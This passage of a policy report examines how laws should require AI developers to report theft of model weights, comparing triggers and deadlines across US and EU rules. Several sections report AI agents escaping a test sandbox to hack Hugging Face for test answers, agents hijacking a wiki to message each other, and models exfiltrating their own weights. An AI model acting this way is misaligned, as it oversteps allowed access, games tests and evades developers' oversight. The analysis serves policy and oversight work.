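| Credible attempt | Warn other developers about the method | Few, though many attempts matter little | Large, because "credible" is a judgement |
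| Confirmed unauthorised access | Warn others, perhaps freeze a server before the thief collects the files | Some, such as staff with outdated permissions | Moderate |
| Confirmed exfiltration | Warn others, prepare defenders, look for the thief | Very few | Small, except over partial copies |
| Resulting harm | Investigate, prepare for the next attack | Almost none | Large, because someone must link the harm to the copy |

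Requiring a report for every alert would inform officials earliest, but a developer could reduce its work by making its alarms less sensitive. Alarms also miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. A law that relied on alerts would therefore have to count tips from staff as alerts too.

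A failed attempt leaves no stolen copy to recover, but it can reveal a method that would work on another developer. Judging how close the attacker came is difficult, since one engineer may think he was two steps from the weights while another thinks the last safeguard would have held. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act leaves that assessment to the developer, provided it is reasonable. Its separate clause on near misses would cover a thief who failed only because his rented server ran out of space, since he was stopped by luck rather than by the developer's safeguards. The EU Code is less demanding. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that signatories must consider near misses when they reassess risks, but that the Code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents.

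A developer may be able to confirm that someone accessed model weights but not that they exfiltrated them. Logs often show that an account opened a file, but less often show what happened to the contents. If a thief hid the transfer in ordinary traffic, a developer required to report only confirmed exfiltration might never have to report the theft.

### What two hundred alerts a year would produce

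Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gets 200 alerts a year about access to its weights and suffers one theft every five years. If the theft sets off one of the 1,000 alerts in that period, a developer that reported every alert would send officials 999 false alarms and one report of a real theft.

Now suppose the developer's analysts check each alert before deciding whether to report it, and report 90% of real thefts and 2% of false alarms. Over five years they would send about 20 false reports and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so about one report in 23 would concern a theft. They would also leave one theft in ten unreported. The table also includes a stricter rule, under which analysts report only cases they are nearly sure of, which are 60% of real thefts and 0.1% of false alarms.

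| What the developer reports | False reports in five years | Chance that a report is real | Thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 999 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Alerts that survive a check | 20 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 10 |
| Nearly certain cases | 1 | 3 in 8 | 4 in 10 |

Ten such developers would send 2,000 reports a year under the first rule and about 42 under the second. A small office could read 42 reports carefully, since the IAEA sorts through more than three times as many incidents involving radioactive material.

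Each additional theft becomes much more expensive to catch as the trigger widens. If each false report costs the developer and the office a combined $20,000, moving from nearly certain cases to checked alerts adds about 19 false reports and catches another 0.3 thefts, or roughly $1.3 million per additional theft. Moving from checked alerts to all alerts adds 979 false reports and catches another 0.1 thefts, or about $196 million per additional theft. Whether even $1.3 million is worth paying depends on what officials can do once they learn of a theft, and the earlier discussion of responses gives mixed reasons to expect that they can do much.

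The result depends heavily on how common theft is. If a developer suffers one theft every fifty years and the checks work equally well, only about one report in 223 involves a real theft. The developer still sends about four reports a year, so its burden hardly changes, but the officials who read them may get used to finding nothing.

The one theft in ten that the analysts miss may also be the worst, because an intelligence service that has recruited an engineer leaves log entries that look like ordinary work, while a clumsy criminal sets off several alarms. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's rules on financial firms' computer incidents require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Combining weak signals could help AI developers too. A developer could treat ten small unexplained transfers from one account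 as a single event and report it, even if it would have dismissed each transfer alone.

Officials could still learn from the alerts that a developer dismisses. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymise some reports and file them periodically. Each quarter, developers could report how many alerts they received, how many they could not dismiss after a check, and why they dismissed the rest. Officials could then see an unusual rise at one developer, or at all of them, without receiving a separate report for each faulty backup.

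### Waiting until someone is hurt

Under the injury condition in California, New York and Illinois, a report is due only if somebody connects an injury to the stolen copy. An attacker's victims will seldom know that he used a model. If investigators find out, they must work out which model he used, and then whether he ran a stolen copy or paid for access. Retraining the copy makes it answer differently from the original, which removes one of the better clues.

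Suppose a stolen model contributes to an injury. If investigators have a 50% chance of noticing that a model was involved, then a 20% chance of identifying it, and then a 50% chance of showing that it was the stolen copy, they will do all three only 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the developer would probably never have to file a report, even though it knew about the theft and somebody was hurt. These numbers are also invented, and the link would be much easier to prove if a careless attacker had kept the files on his laptop.

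The injury condition also leaves out large financial losses. The state laws have a separate category for harm from a catastrophic risk, but it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If thieves used a stolen model to take $900 million from banks and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under either category.

Gomez and colleagues criticise rules that require a report only after harm that the developer cannot see. Their framework for deciding which AI incidents other countries should hear about lists theft of weights among the few events that need no proof of harm. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They would allow such a rule when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, there is little time to intervene, and no single party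 can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

Theft of frontier weights clearly meets the last condition. Whether severe harm is likely depends on the model and the thief, which is a reason to limit the duty to models with dangerous abilities. The time to intervene may be short, or may have passed before the developer notices the theft. Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on ten incidents and variations of them, but none of the ten was a theft of weights, so this part of the framework rests mainly on the comparison with disease.

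The argument for the harm trigger is that it is certain and imposes little burden. A death is easy to establish, whereas two competent engineers may disagree for days about whether an intruder reached a file. A state can fairly fine a company for a late report only if the company could tell that a report was due. The harm trigger also produces few reports, so a small state office can handle them, and fewer documents describe how to break into a developer's systems. Developers can investigate every suspicion freely, because nothing they find in their own logs will by itself create a duty to report.

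These are good reasons to reject a duty to report every alert, but they are much weaker against a duty to report confirmed exfiltration. In the invented example, that duty would produce at most one report every five years, so waiting for an injury saves the developer little work. Waiting also provides only part of the certainty it seems to offer. A death is easy to establish, but the law requires that it resulted from the theft, which is usually harder to prove than the copying.

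### How the definitions handled the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how the new definitions apply to a real event, though it involved no known theft of frontier weights. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, some of which ran on an unreleased model. The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Most people would expect a law on critical safety incidents to cover this.

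Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against the definition that the three states share. Three of the definition's four categories require harm at levels the breach did not reach. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer and applies only when all three of its elements are present.

First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every means available, and the public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did.

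Second, this must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment, and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this element.

The third element, that the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused no injuries and limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Better hacking skills raise the potential for disaster, but so do most improvements in a model. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report.

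A definition that requires several disputed elements at once is much narrower than one that requires any single element. If a regulator had a 70% chance of proving the first element, 80% for the second and 30% for the third, and the chances were independent, it would prove all three only about 17% of the time. New York's first bill had a milder version of this problem, because a theft of weights counted only if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

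The federal bills would have made the breach easier to classify. The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control without requiring an injury, though a company could dispute what counts as losing control. Moran's bill, as introduced in the U.S. House, covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to gain unauthorised access to systems. OpenAI might have invoked the bill's exemption for behaviour that appears solely because a test was designed to elicit it. But the exemption does not apply if the behaviour indicates what the model would do in ordinary use, and a successful attack on an outside company would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of the test.

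Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents like it may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before the companies' incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

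A separate dispute is whether the Act covers a model still in testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four EU lawmakers say current rules do not cover such models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower reading, that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt this reading because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026)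 is closer to the Commission's view and argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

The most valuable weights to steal are often those of a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. If a spy copied them a month before release, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report the theft because no model was on the market and the theft had no effect there. A law can avoid this argument by covering weights from the start of training, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

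OpenAI's later conduct suggests that an unclear threshold leads to uneven reporting. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed a serious incident report about this, though Hennis doubts that the event met the Act's definition. When the Commission spoke to Euractiv, OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two incidents differently, but outsiders can't tell whether it followed a consistent rule.

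A clause in the Code recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which Hennis thinks helps to explain why a company would report an event it might not have to. The Commission takes the same position with its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A similar clause in an American law would make it easier for a developer to report a theft when it was unsure whether the duty applied.

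### Cases that fit the definitions badly

Access without copying is probably the most common hard case. An employee whose permission ended last week may open the weight files to finish a task. The FRONTIER Act, read literally, would make that a federal incident. Exempting all employees would be a mistake, since an insider can copy weights more easily than anyone else. A better rule might require a report of unauthorised access unless the developer can show that no usable copy left its systems. The developer could then close the employee's case in an hour if its logs were good, but would otherwise have to report it.

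Moran's bill defines weights as values or other internal parts of a model "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use" of it. This sensibly covers a compressed copy, like the one that leaked from Mistral's customer, but probably excludes half of a model's layers, or encrypted files without the key. The developer might still have to report the theft of half a model as a credible attempt to get all of it. But three thieves working together could each take a third, and a developer that looked at each theft separately might conclude that none had a credible prospect of success. The financial rule on combining related incidents would also close this gap.

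If a developer builds a product by adjusting a model that anyone can download, a thief needs to steal only the adjustments, which may take up a tiny fraction of the space of the full model. Moran's definition seems to cover the adjustments if they enable use of the finished model, but a rule based on the number of gigabytes taken would not.

A definition based on training computation fits old and unfinished models poorly. A model that meets the threshold will always meet it, so a developer could still have to report the theft of a frontier model ten years after everyone else had surpassed it. The definition may also miss a snapshot from partway through training. If a developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a thief copies the weights after 9 × 10^25, the snapshot falls below the 10^26 threshold, although it may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Moran's bill would let the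 Commerce Department set thresholds based on capability, which fit both cases better but require somebody to test the models and keep the list current.

When weights leave through a cloud host or partner, the evidence may be split between two companies. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single organisation can see all the signs of an AI incident. The host can see the traffic but may not know which files hold weights, and the developer, which does know, cannot see the traffic. If only the developer has a duty to report, that duty starts when the host tells it, so a useful law would also require the host to pass on a suspicion promptly. The word "unauthorised" may not cover a partner that moves a licensed copy to a forbidden country, because the partner was allowed to open the files. The law should therefore separately cover transfers that break the terms of the licence.

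Nobody needs a report that someone has copied a model anyone may download. But some open licences bar certain users or uses, and a strict reading could treat a barred user's download as unauthorised access. An express exemption for copying public weights would prevent that. It should not extend to tampering, because a hacker who secretly replaces the official files with an altered version can harm everyone who downloads them afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's trigger includes unauthorised modification, so it would cover such tampering if the model is large enough to count as a frontier model. The exemption should also apply only once the files are public, since someone who steals them a month before a planned release gets the model a month before the public does.

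A model might also copy its own weights to an outside system. Moran's bill covers behaviour suggesting that a model is autonomously trying to move weights without permission "outside of a testing environment". Those words could describe where the behaviour takes place or where the weights are going. If they describe where the behaviour takes place, a developer would not have to report a model that tried to send its weights to the internet during a test, although the Hugging Face breach showed that agents can reach the internet from a supposedly closed test. If the transfer succeeded, the bill's separate words about evidence of exfiltration would probably cover it. For failed attempts, a drafter could require a report whenever the real weights were within the model's reach and exempt tests that use dummy files, which researchers may run thousands of times to provoke this behaviour.

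## Whether short deadlines protect or expose the developer

A short deadline may force a developer to report a theft while the thief is still in its systems. How much this exposes the developer depends mainly on who can read the report. Under American AI laws and bills, the report is a confidential notice to a government office. But much of the criticism of short deadlines comes from listed companies, which must announce serious cyber incidents publicly under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

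The banks that complain most about the SEC's rule also distinguish between confidential and public reports. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reports that they accept confidential reports to their regulators but object to public ones, which show attackers that a company is weakened. The table applies the same distinction to six harms that a short deadline might cause.

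| Possible harm | Confidential notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave the response to write reports | Yes | Yes, and customers, investors and journalists want answers too |
| The first account is wrong | Officials may act on it | Customers and investors may act on it, and lawyers may quote it |
| The intruder learns that the victim has noticed | Only through a leak | Likely |
| Other attackers learn of a weakness | Only through a leak | Possible if the announcement has technical detail |
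| Lawsuits | Few while the notice stays secret | Common |
| A store of reports becomes worth attacking | Yes | No, since anyone can already read them |

### What a developer can gain from early notice

The government can sometimes do what a victim cannot do alone. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid 75 bitcoin to hackers who had attacked its computers. It had told the FBI early, and within about a month agents traced and seized roughly 64 of the coins. Unlike seized bitcoin, weights on a seized server are lost to the thief only if he has no other copy, so a developer can expect this kind of help to work for a much shorter time after a theft.

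Few reporting laws oblige the government to help the company that reports, though the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and hospitals, comes close. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The national response team should then reply, within another 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, only requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review what the developer sends.

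A fixed deadline can also settle disputes inside the company about when to report. Without one, a security chief who wants to call the FBI may lose to a lawyer who wants to wait. NIS2 further weakens the lawyer's case for waiting, because under it notifying the authorities does not by itself increase the company's liability.

Other companies gain from warnings. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, introduced a more detailed form for voluntary incident reports in November 2026. The form describes attacks in a standard vocabulary, which should help analysts notice when two apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign. The company that reports first benefits least, though it gains if it is the next target and another company has already reported.

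### Telling everyone in four business days

Since December 2023, a listed company has had to disclose a "material" cyber incident, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor, within four business days of deciding that it is material. This applies even if the company has not yet contained the incident, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*. A company also cannot wait for an investigation to finish, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*, which relays the SEC's example of an attack on a firm's "crown jewels". The weights of a frontier model would presumably count as crown jewels at Alphabet or Meta, which are both listed. Either company might therefore have to publicly disclose a theft that California would not require it to report even in confidence.

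Under the SEC's disclosure rule, the company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response and add missing facts in a later filing, according to *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (Gerding, 2023). Gerding ran the SEC division in charge of the rule at the time. This answers part of the complaint from ICBA (2026), a group of community banks, that prescriptive disclosure rules hand attackers a roadmap. But the intruder still learns from the announcement that the company has noticed him.

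Only the Attorney General can grant a delay to address that problem. The delay lasts up to 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more and then, in extraordinary circumstances, another 60. The test under the Department of Justice (2023) guidelines is whether the announcement would endanger national security or public safety, which is separate from whether the incident itself does. A company might qualify if the attackers used a flaw that nobody can yet fix, or if officials were about to seize the attackers' servers or arrest someone. The theft of a frontier model's weights through an unknown software flaw would probably qualify. If the thief had bribed an engineer instead, the developer might get no delay, however dangerous the model was, unless an arrest was expected. Senior officials did not expect many incidents to qualify, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *DOJ, FBI and SEC Issue Guidance*.

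AT&T did qualify for a delay. Between 14 and 25 April 2024, hackers copied records of calls and texts for nearly all of its wireless customers, according to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to the Attorney General (Grassley, 2024). *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company learned on 19 April that somebody claimed to have the records, so the copying continued for six more days. The Justice Department approved delays in disclosure on 9 May and 5 June, and the public learned of the theft on 12 July.

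In its filing, AT&T (2024) said it was working with law enforcement on arrests, and by then the authorities had caught at least one person. The delay may have helped them catch him, though the public record doesn't show that he would have escaped if AT&T had announced the breach earlier. The delay also left more than 90 million people unaware for weeks that a stranger might know whom they had called, and Grassley asked the department to explain itself. It didn't prevent lawsuits either, and AT&T later agreed to pay $28 million to settle customers' claims over this breach.

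Delaying public notice of stolen weights would harm ordinary people less, since they can do little with the news, but officials would have to warn software makers privately in the meantime.

A deadline can also give an extortionist something to threaten. In November 2023 a ransomware group called AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have stolen from, had not disclosed the breach. The SEC's new disclosure rule was still a month from taking effect, so MeridianLink had missed no deadline under it. Five banking associations cite the episode in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance* (2025) as an example of criminals using the rule against companies. But the threat only works on a company that hasn't reported. A thief who threatened to tell the Commerce Department about a developer's stolen weights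 would have no leverage if the department already knew. If the reports are confidential, MeridianLink's experience is, if anything, a reason to report early.

The associations' petition also argues that the rule forces premature announcements that harm companies and tell investors little. Some evidence supports the claim that the announcements tell investors little. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the first year's filings in late 2024 and found that fewer than one in ten described the incident's material impact. SIFMA adds that SEC staff wrote to most of the companies that filed in the first seven months, and that many of the letters revealed a basic disagreement about what the rule meant. The evidence that early announcements harm companies consists mostly of the banks' own claims. A count of vague filings cannot show whether an announcement drew further attacks or led an intruder to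 do more damage. According to Free Writings, the associations asked the SEC again in April 2026 to repeal or narrow the rule.

### How a late start undoes a short window

AT&T's dates also show that a deadline of "four business days" can fall weeks after a company first hears of a theft, because the clock starts when the company decides the breach is material. AT&T had two delays of at most 30 days each and described its July filing as timely, so its original deadline was probably no earlier than 13 May. That would mean it decided the breach was material on or after 7 May, at least 18 days after it first heard of the theft. The table shows when a first report would have been due under other rules if each clock had started when AT&T heard the claim.

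| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| 24 hours from discovery | 20 April |
| 72 hours from discovery | 22 April |
| 7 days from discovery | 26 April |
| 15 days from discovery | 4 May |
| 4 business days from determination (the SEC's rule, without the delays) | 13 May or later |

A window of 15 days from discovery would have produced a report at least nine days before a window of four business days from determination. Even a 72-hour window is slower than 15 days from discovery if it starts at determination and the company takes more than 12 days to decide. New York's legislators fought the governor over the number of days, but a developer whose deadline starts at its own determination can undo much of what they won by taking longer to decide.

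The SEC chose to start the clock late partly because some companies face attacks every day, most of which would not interest an investor. Gerding also stressed that consulting the FBI or CISA does not start the clock, so a company can ask for help early without committing itself to an announcement. The only limit on its deliberation is that it must decide "without unreasonable delay". This is hard to enforce from outside because each extra day of analysis, taken alone, looks diligent.

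A deadline that runs from discovery starts earliest, but it leaves open what the company has to discover. If an odd log entry counts, false alarms will trigger most deadlines. Reasonable belief is a middle option, and the EU has the most experience with a similar standard. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. European regulators interpret "aware" as reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, and they allow the company a short investigation first.

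Regulators have also had to decide whose knowledge of a breach starts the deadline. On 26 December 2018 a contractor for Twitter received a report of a bug that had exposed private posts. Twitter's lawyers were treating it as a possible data breach by 3 January, but because of a mistake nobody told the data protection officer until 7 January. Twitter notified the Irish regulator the next day, which was on time if the deadline ran from when that officer was told. The regulator decided that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000. If the regulator had counted from 7 January, Twitter's own mistake would have given it four more days to report. A law on stolen weights could avoid this dispute by counting the knowledge of any employee or contractor who handles security.

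A law could give a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that weights were stolen, but require notice no later than, say, seven days after the first credible sign of theft. The developer would have time to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a faulty backup, but could not delay the report for a month while it investigated.

### Twenty-four hours in Europe

NIS2 spreads the work over three reports. The early warning at 24 hours covers little more than whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. A fuller notification with a first assessment of severity follows at 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The directive's preamble states that reporting should not pull staff away from handling the incident, which is easier to achieve when the first report is only a few lines long.

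The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies similar stages to companies that make software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, 72 hours to give more detail, and 14 days after a fix is available to submit a final report. The Act mostly doesn't cover models that customers reach only through the developer's servers, but its drafting led to the most direct argument so far over whether a quick confidential report is itself dangerous.

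In October 2023 more than fifty security experts signed an open letter against the draft. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to an up-to-date list of software with unpatched flaws. Spies and criminals would want to steal the list, and some governments might be tempted to use it themselves. The experts wanted companies to report only after releasing a fix.

Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but limited who sees the report. The national response team that receives it may withhold it from other countries' teams for good security reasons. In the most sensitive cases ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and roughly what kind of attack occurred. These limits reduce the number of copies, but the list the experts feared still exists, and the system has been operating for only a few months, which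 is too short to tell whether they were right.

Someone who steals a report of an unpatched software flaw can attack every user of that product, perhaps millions of them. A report of stolen weights is less useful to an attacker because it describes how a thief got into one developer's systems, and the developer can close that hole itself, often within hours. The danger lasts longer if the hole was in software that its competitors also use.

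Short deadlines also lead companies to make unnecessary reports. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's data regulator said its breach helpline was getting about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to its staff, that they had nothing to report. Some companies were reporting everything to be safe. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches that pose a high risk to people.

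An office that took reports of stolen weights would have this problem on a much smaller scale, because the GDPR covers millions of organisations and only a handful train frontier models. The helpline is still worth copying, because a developer that could describe a doubtful case by phone and hear that no report was due would have less reason to file one just in case.

### An American 72-hour rule, still waiting

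The United States has a general reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will give companies 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These deadlines do not bind companies yet. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, when Mascellino reported that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

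CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule could matter a good deal for weights. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* gives CISA's estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so it would probably cover a large AI developer. An incident is reportable if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, as the theft of a frontier model's weights seems to. If the final rule keeps these definitions, a developer would have to report a theft to CISA even if nobody had been hurt, which none of the three state AI laws requires.

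The definitions may change. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers at public meetings in June 2026 asked CISA to stop covering companies merely because of their size. Coverage would then depend on criteria for each sector, which might not cover a company that only trains and sells AI models. Speakers also warned that CISA would be overwhelmed by reports of little value. The agency made no promises and repeatedly asked speakers to suggest wording.

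A developer might still have to file much the same report twice. CIRCIA exempts a company that has already reported substantially the same information to another federal agency within a similar time, but only if the two agencies have agreed to share reports. Fein and colleagues write that CISA's proposal did not name any existing rule that would qualify. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department and CISA would need such an agreement before the first theft. Without one, the same engineers would have to report to both within the same 72 hours.

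### When attackers reach the government's files

Speakers at the June meetings also worried that CISA would be collecting descriptions of many companies' systems and unrepaired weaknesses in one place. In a recent example, an intruder got into CISA's own Chemical Security Assessment Tool in January 2024. Chemical plants had used this online system to submit security plans and assessments of their vulnerabilities. The intruder exploited a flaw in remote-access software made by Ivanti, installed a program for running commands, and used it several times over two days.

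CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, and the files were encrypted. But about five months after the intrusion, it warned the plants that he might have seen their submissions. The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, so the agency was still holding detailed plans for a programme that no longer operated. Grassley complained to CISA about the exposure of information on the workings of American infrastructure.

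A confidential store of reports can be worth attacking even if it contains no technical secrets. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and read companies' results before publication. American authorities later said that the hackers and the traders they worked with made more than $4 million from the stolen information. Early news that a listed company's best model had been stolen or leaked would be worth money to traders in the same way.

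The risk of a leak depends as much on how many offices hold the reports as on how well each office protects them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department and any state attorney general who opted in would hold the reports. Suppose each office has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one serious breach that year is then 1% if only one office holds the reports, but about 40% if the department and all fifty states do. The bill would let the Under Secretary write rules for secure transmission to the states, but these rules would not protect the reports after they arrived.

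### A report in stages

A single reporting design for stolen weights can combine NIS2, the SEC's delay, and Arnold and Llerena's proposal for a simple notice followed by a thorough report. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Stage | When | Content | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief notice by phone or a separate secure channel | 24 hours after reasonable belief | Developer, model, whether copying may still be under way, a person to call | A duty officer and those who can help at once |
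| Working report | 7 days | How the weights left, who may have them, which safeguard failed, how sure the developer is of each point | A small federal team, which warns others without naming the victim |
| Full report | 30 days after containment | Causes and repairs | The same team |
| Publication | When it no longer helps an attacker, with a fixed maximum delay | The theft and its lessons | Everyone |

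Diverting staff from the response is the easiest harm to reduce. Suppose six people work twelve-hour days on the response, which gives them 216 hours of work in the first three days. A report that takes 60 hours would use 28% of that time, while a notice that takes three hours would use about 1%. The saving disappears if several agencies each want their own notice and then call with questions, so one office needs to receive the notice for all of them.

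The brief notice also contains few claims that could turn out to be wrong. The working report contains more, and Fireworks' account of its first breach shows how much a company's understanding can change in a month. The developer can amend the report later, but by then officials may have acted on the error, for example by spending a week warning companies about the wrong software. Asking the developer to say how sure it is of each point would help officials decide what can wait.

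A confidential notice alerts the intruder only if he can read it, but a developer with an intruder in its network should assume that he can also read its email. A phone call from outside the network easily avoids this problem. Hiding a report from an insider is harder, since he may work near the people who write it. The working report could wait until they have ruled out their colleagues, but the first call should not.

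The weakness that let the thief in remains a problem because the team must know about it to warn anyone. Officials could read the most sensitive pages at the developer's offices, which would keep the weakness out of government files. The FRONTIER Act already allows large developers to impose such conditions on the auditors who check their compliance, including a ban on copying or removing documents. But on-site reading works badly while the intruder may still be in the developer's systems, and it is slow when other companies need the detail the same day.

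Delaying publication postpones lawsuits but does not prevent them, as AT&T found. Use protection would keep the report itself out of some of those lawsuits. A publicly listed developer would also still have to meet the SEC's deadline of four business days under any confidential scheme, so a theft that met none of the Department of Justice's conditions for delay would become public long before the full report was due. Congress could close that gap by letting the office that receives the brief notice request the delay on the developer's behalf. The department has said it will revisit its guidelines once CIRCIA's rules are final, and it could then explain how it would treat stolen weights.

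The stored reports remain a target for attackers. Deleting technical details once the developer and its competitors have fixed the vulnerability would make the reports less useful to steal, and would avoid the position CISA was in with its chemical plant records. The theft itself is harder to hide. From 2028, the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to send Congress and the President a yearly summary of incidents with the names removed. If the summary mentions one theft and only five companies could have been the victim, a reader has a one in five chance of guessing which it was, and a competitor among the five that knows it wasn't the victim has a one in four chance.
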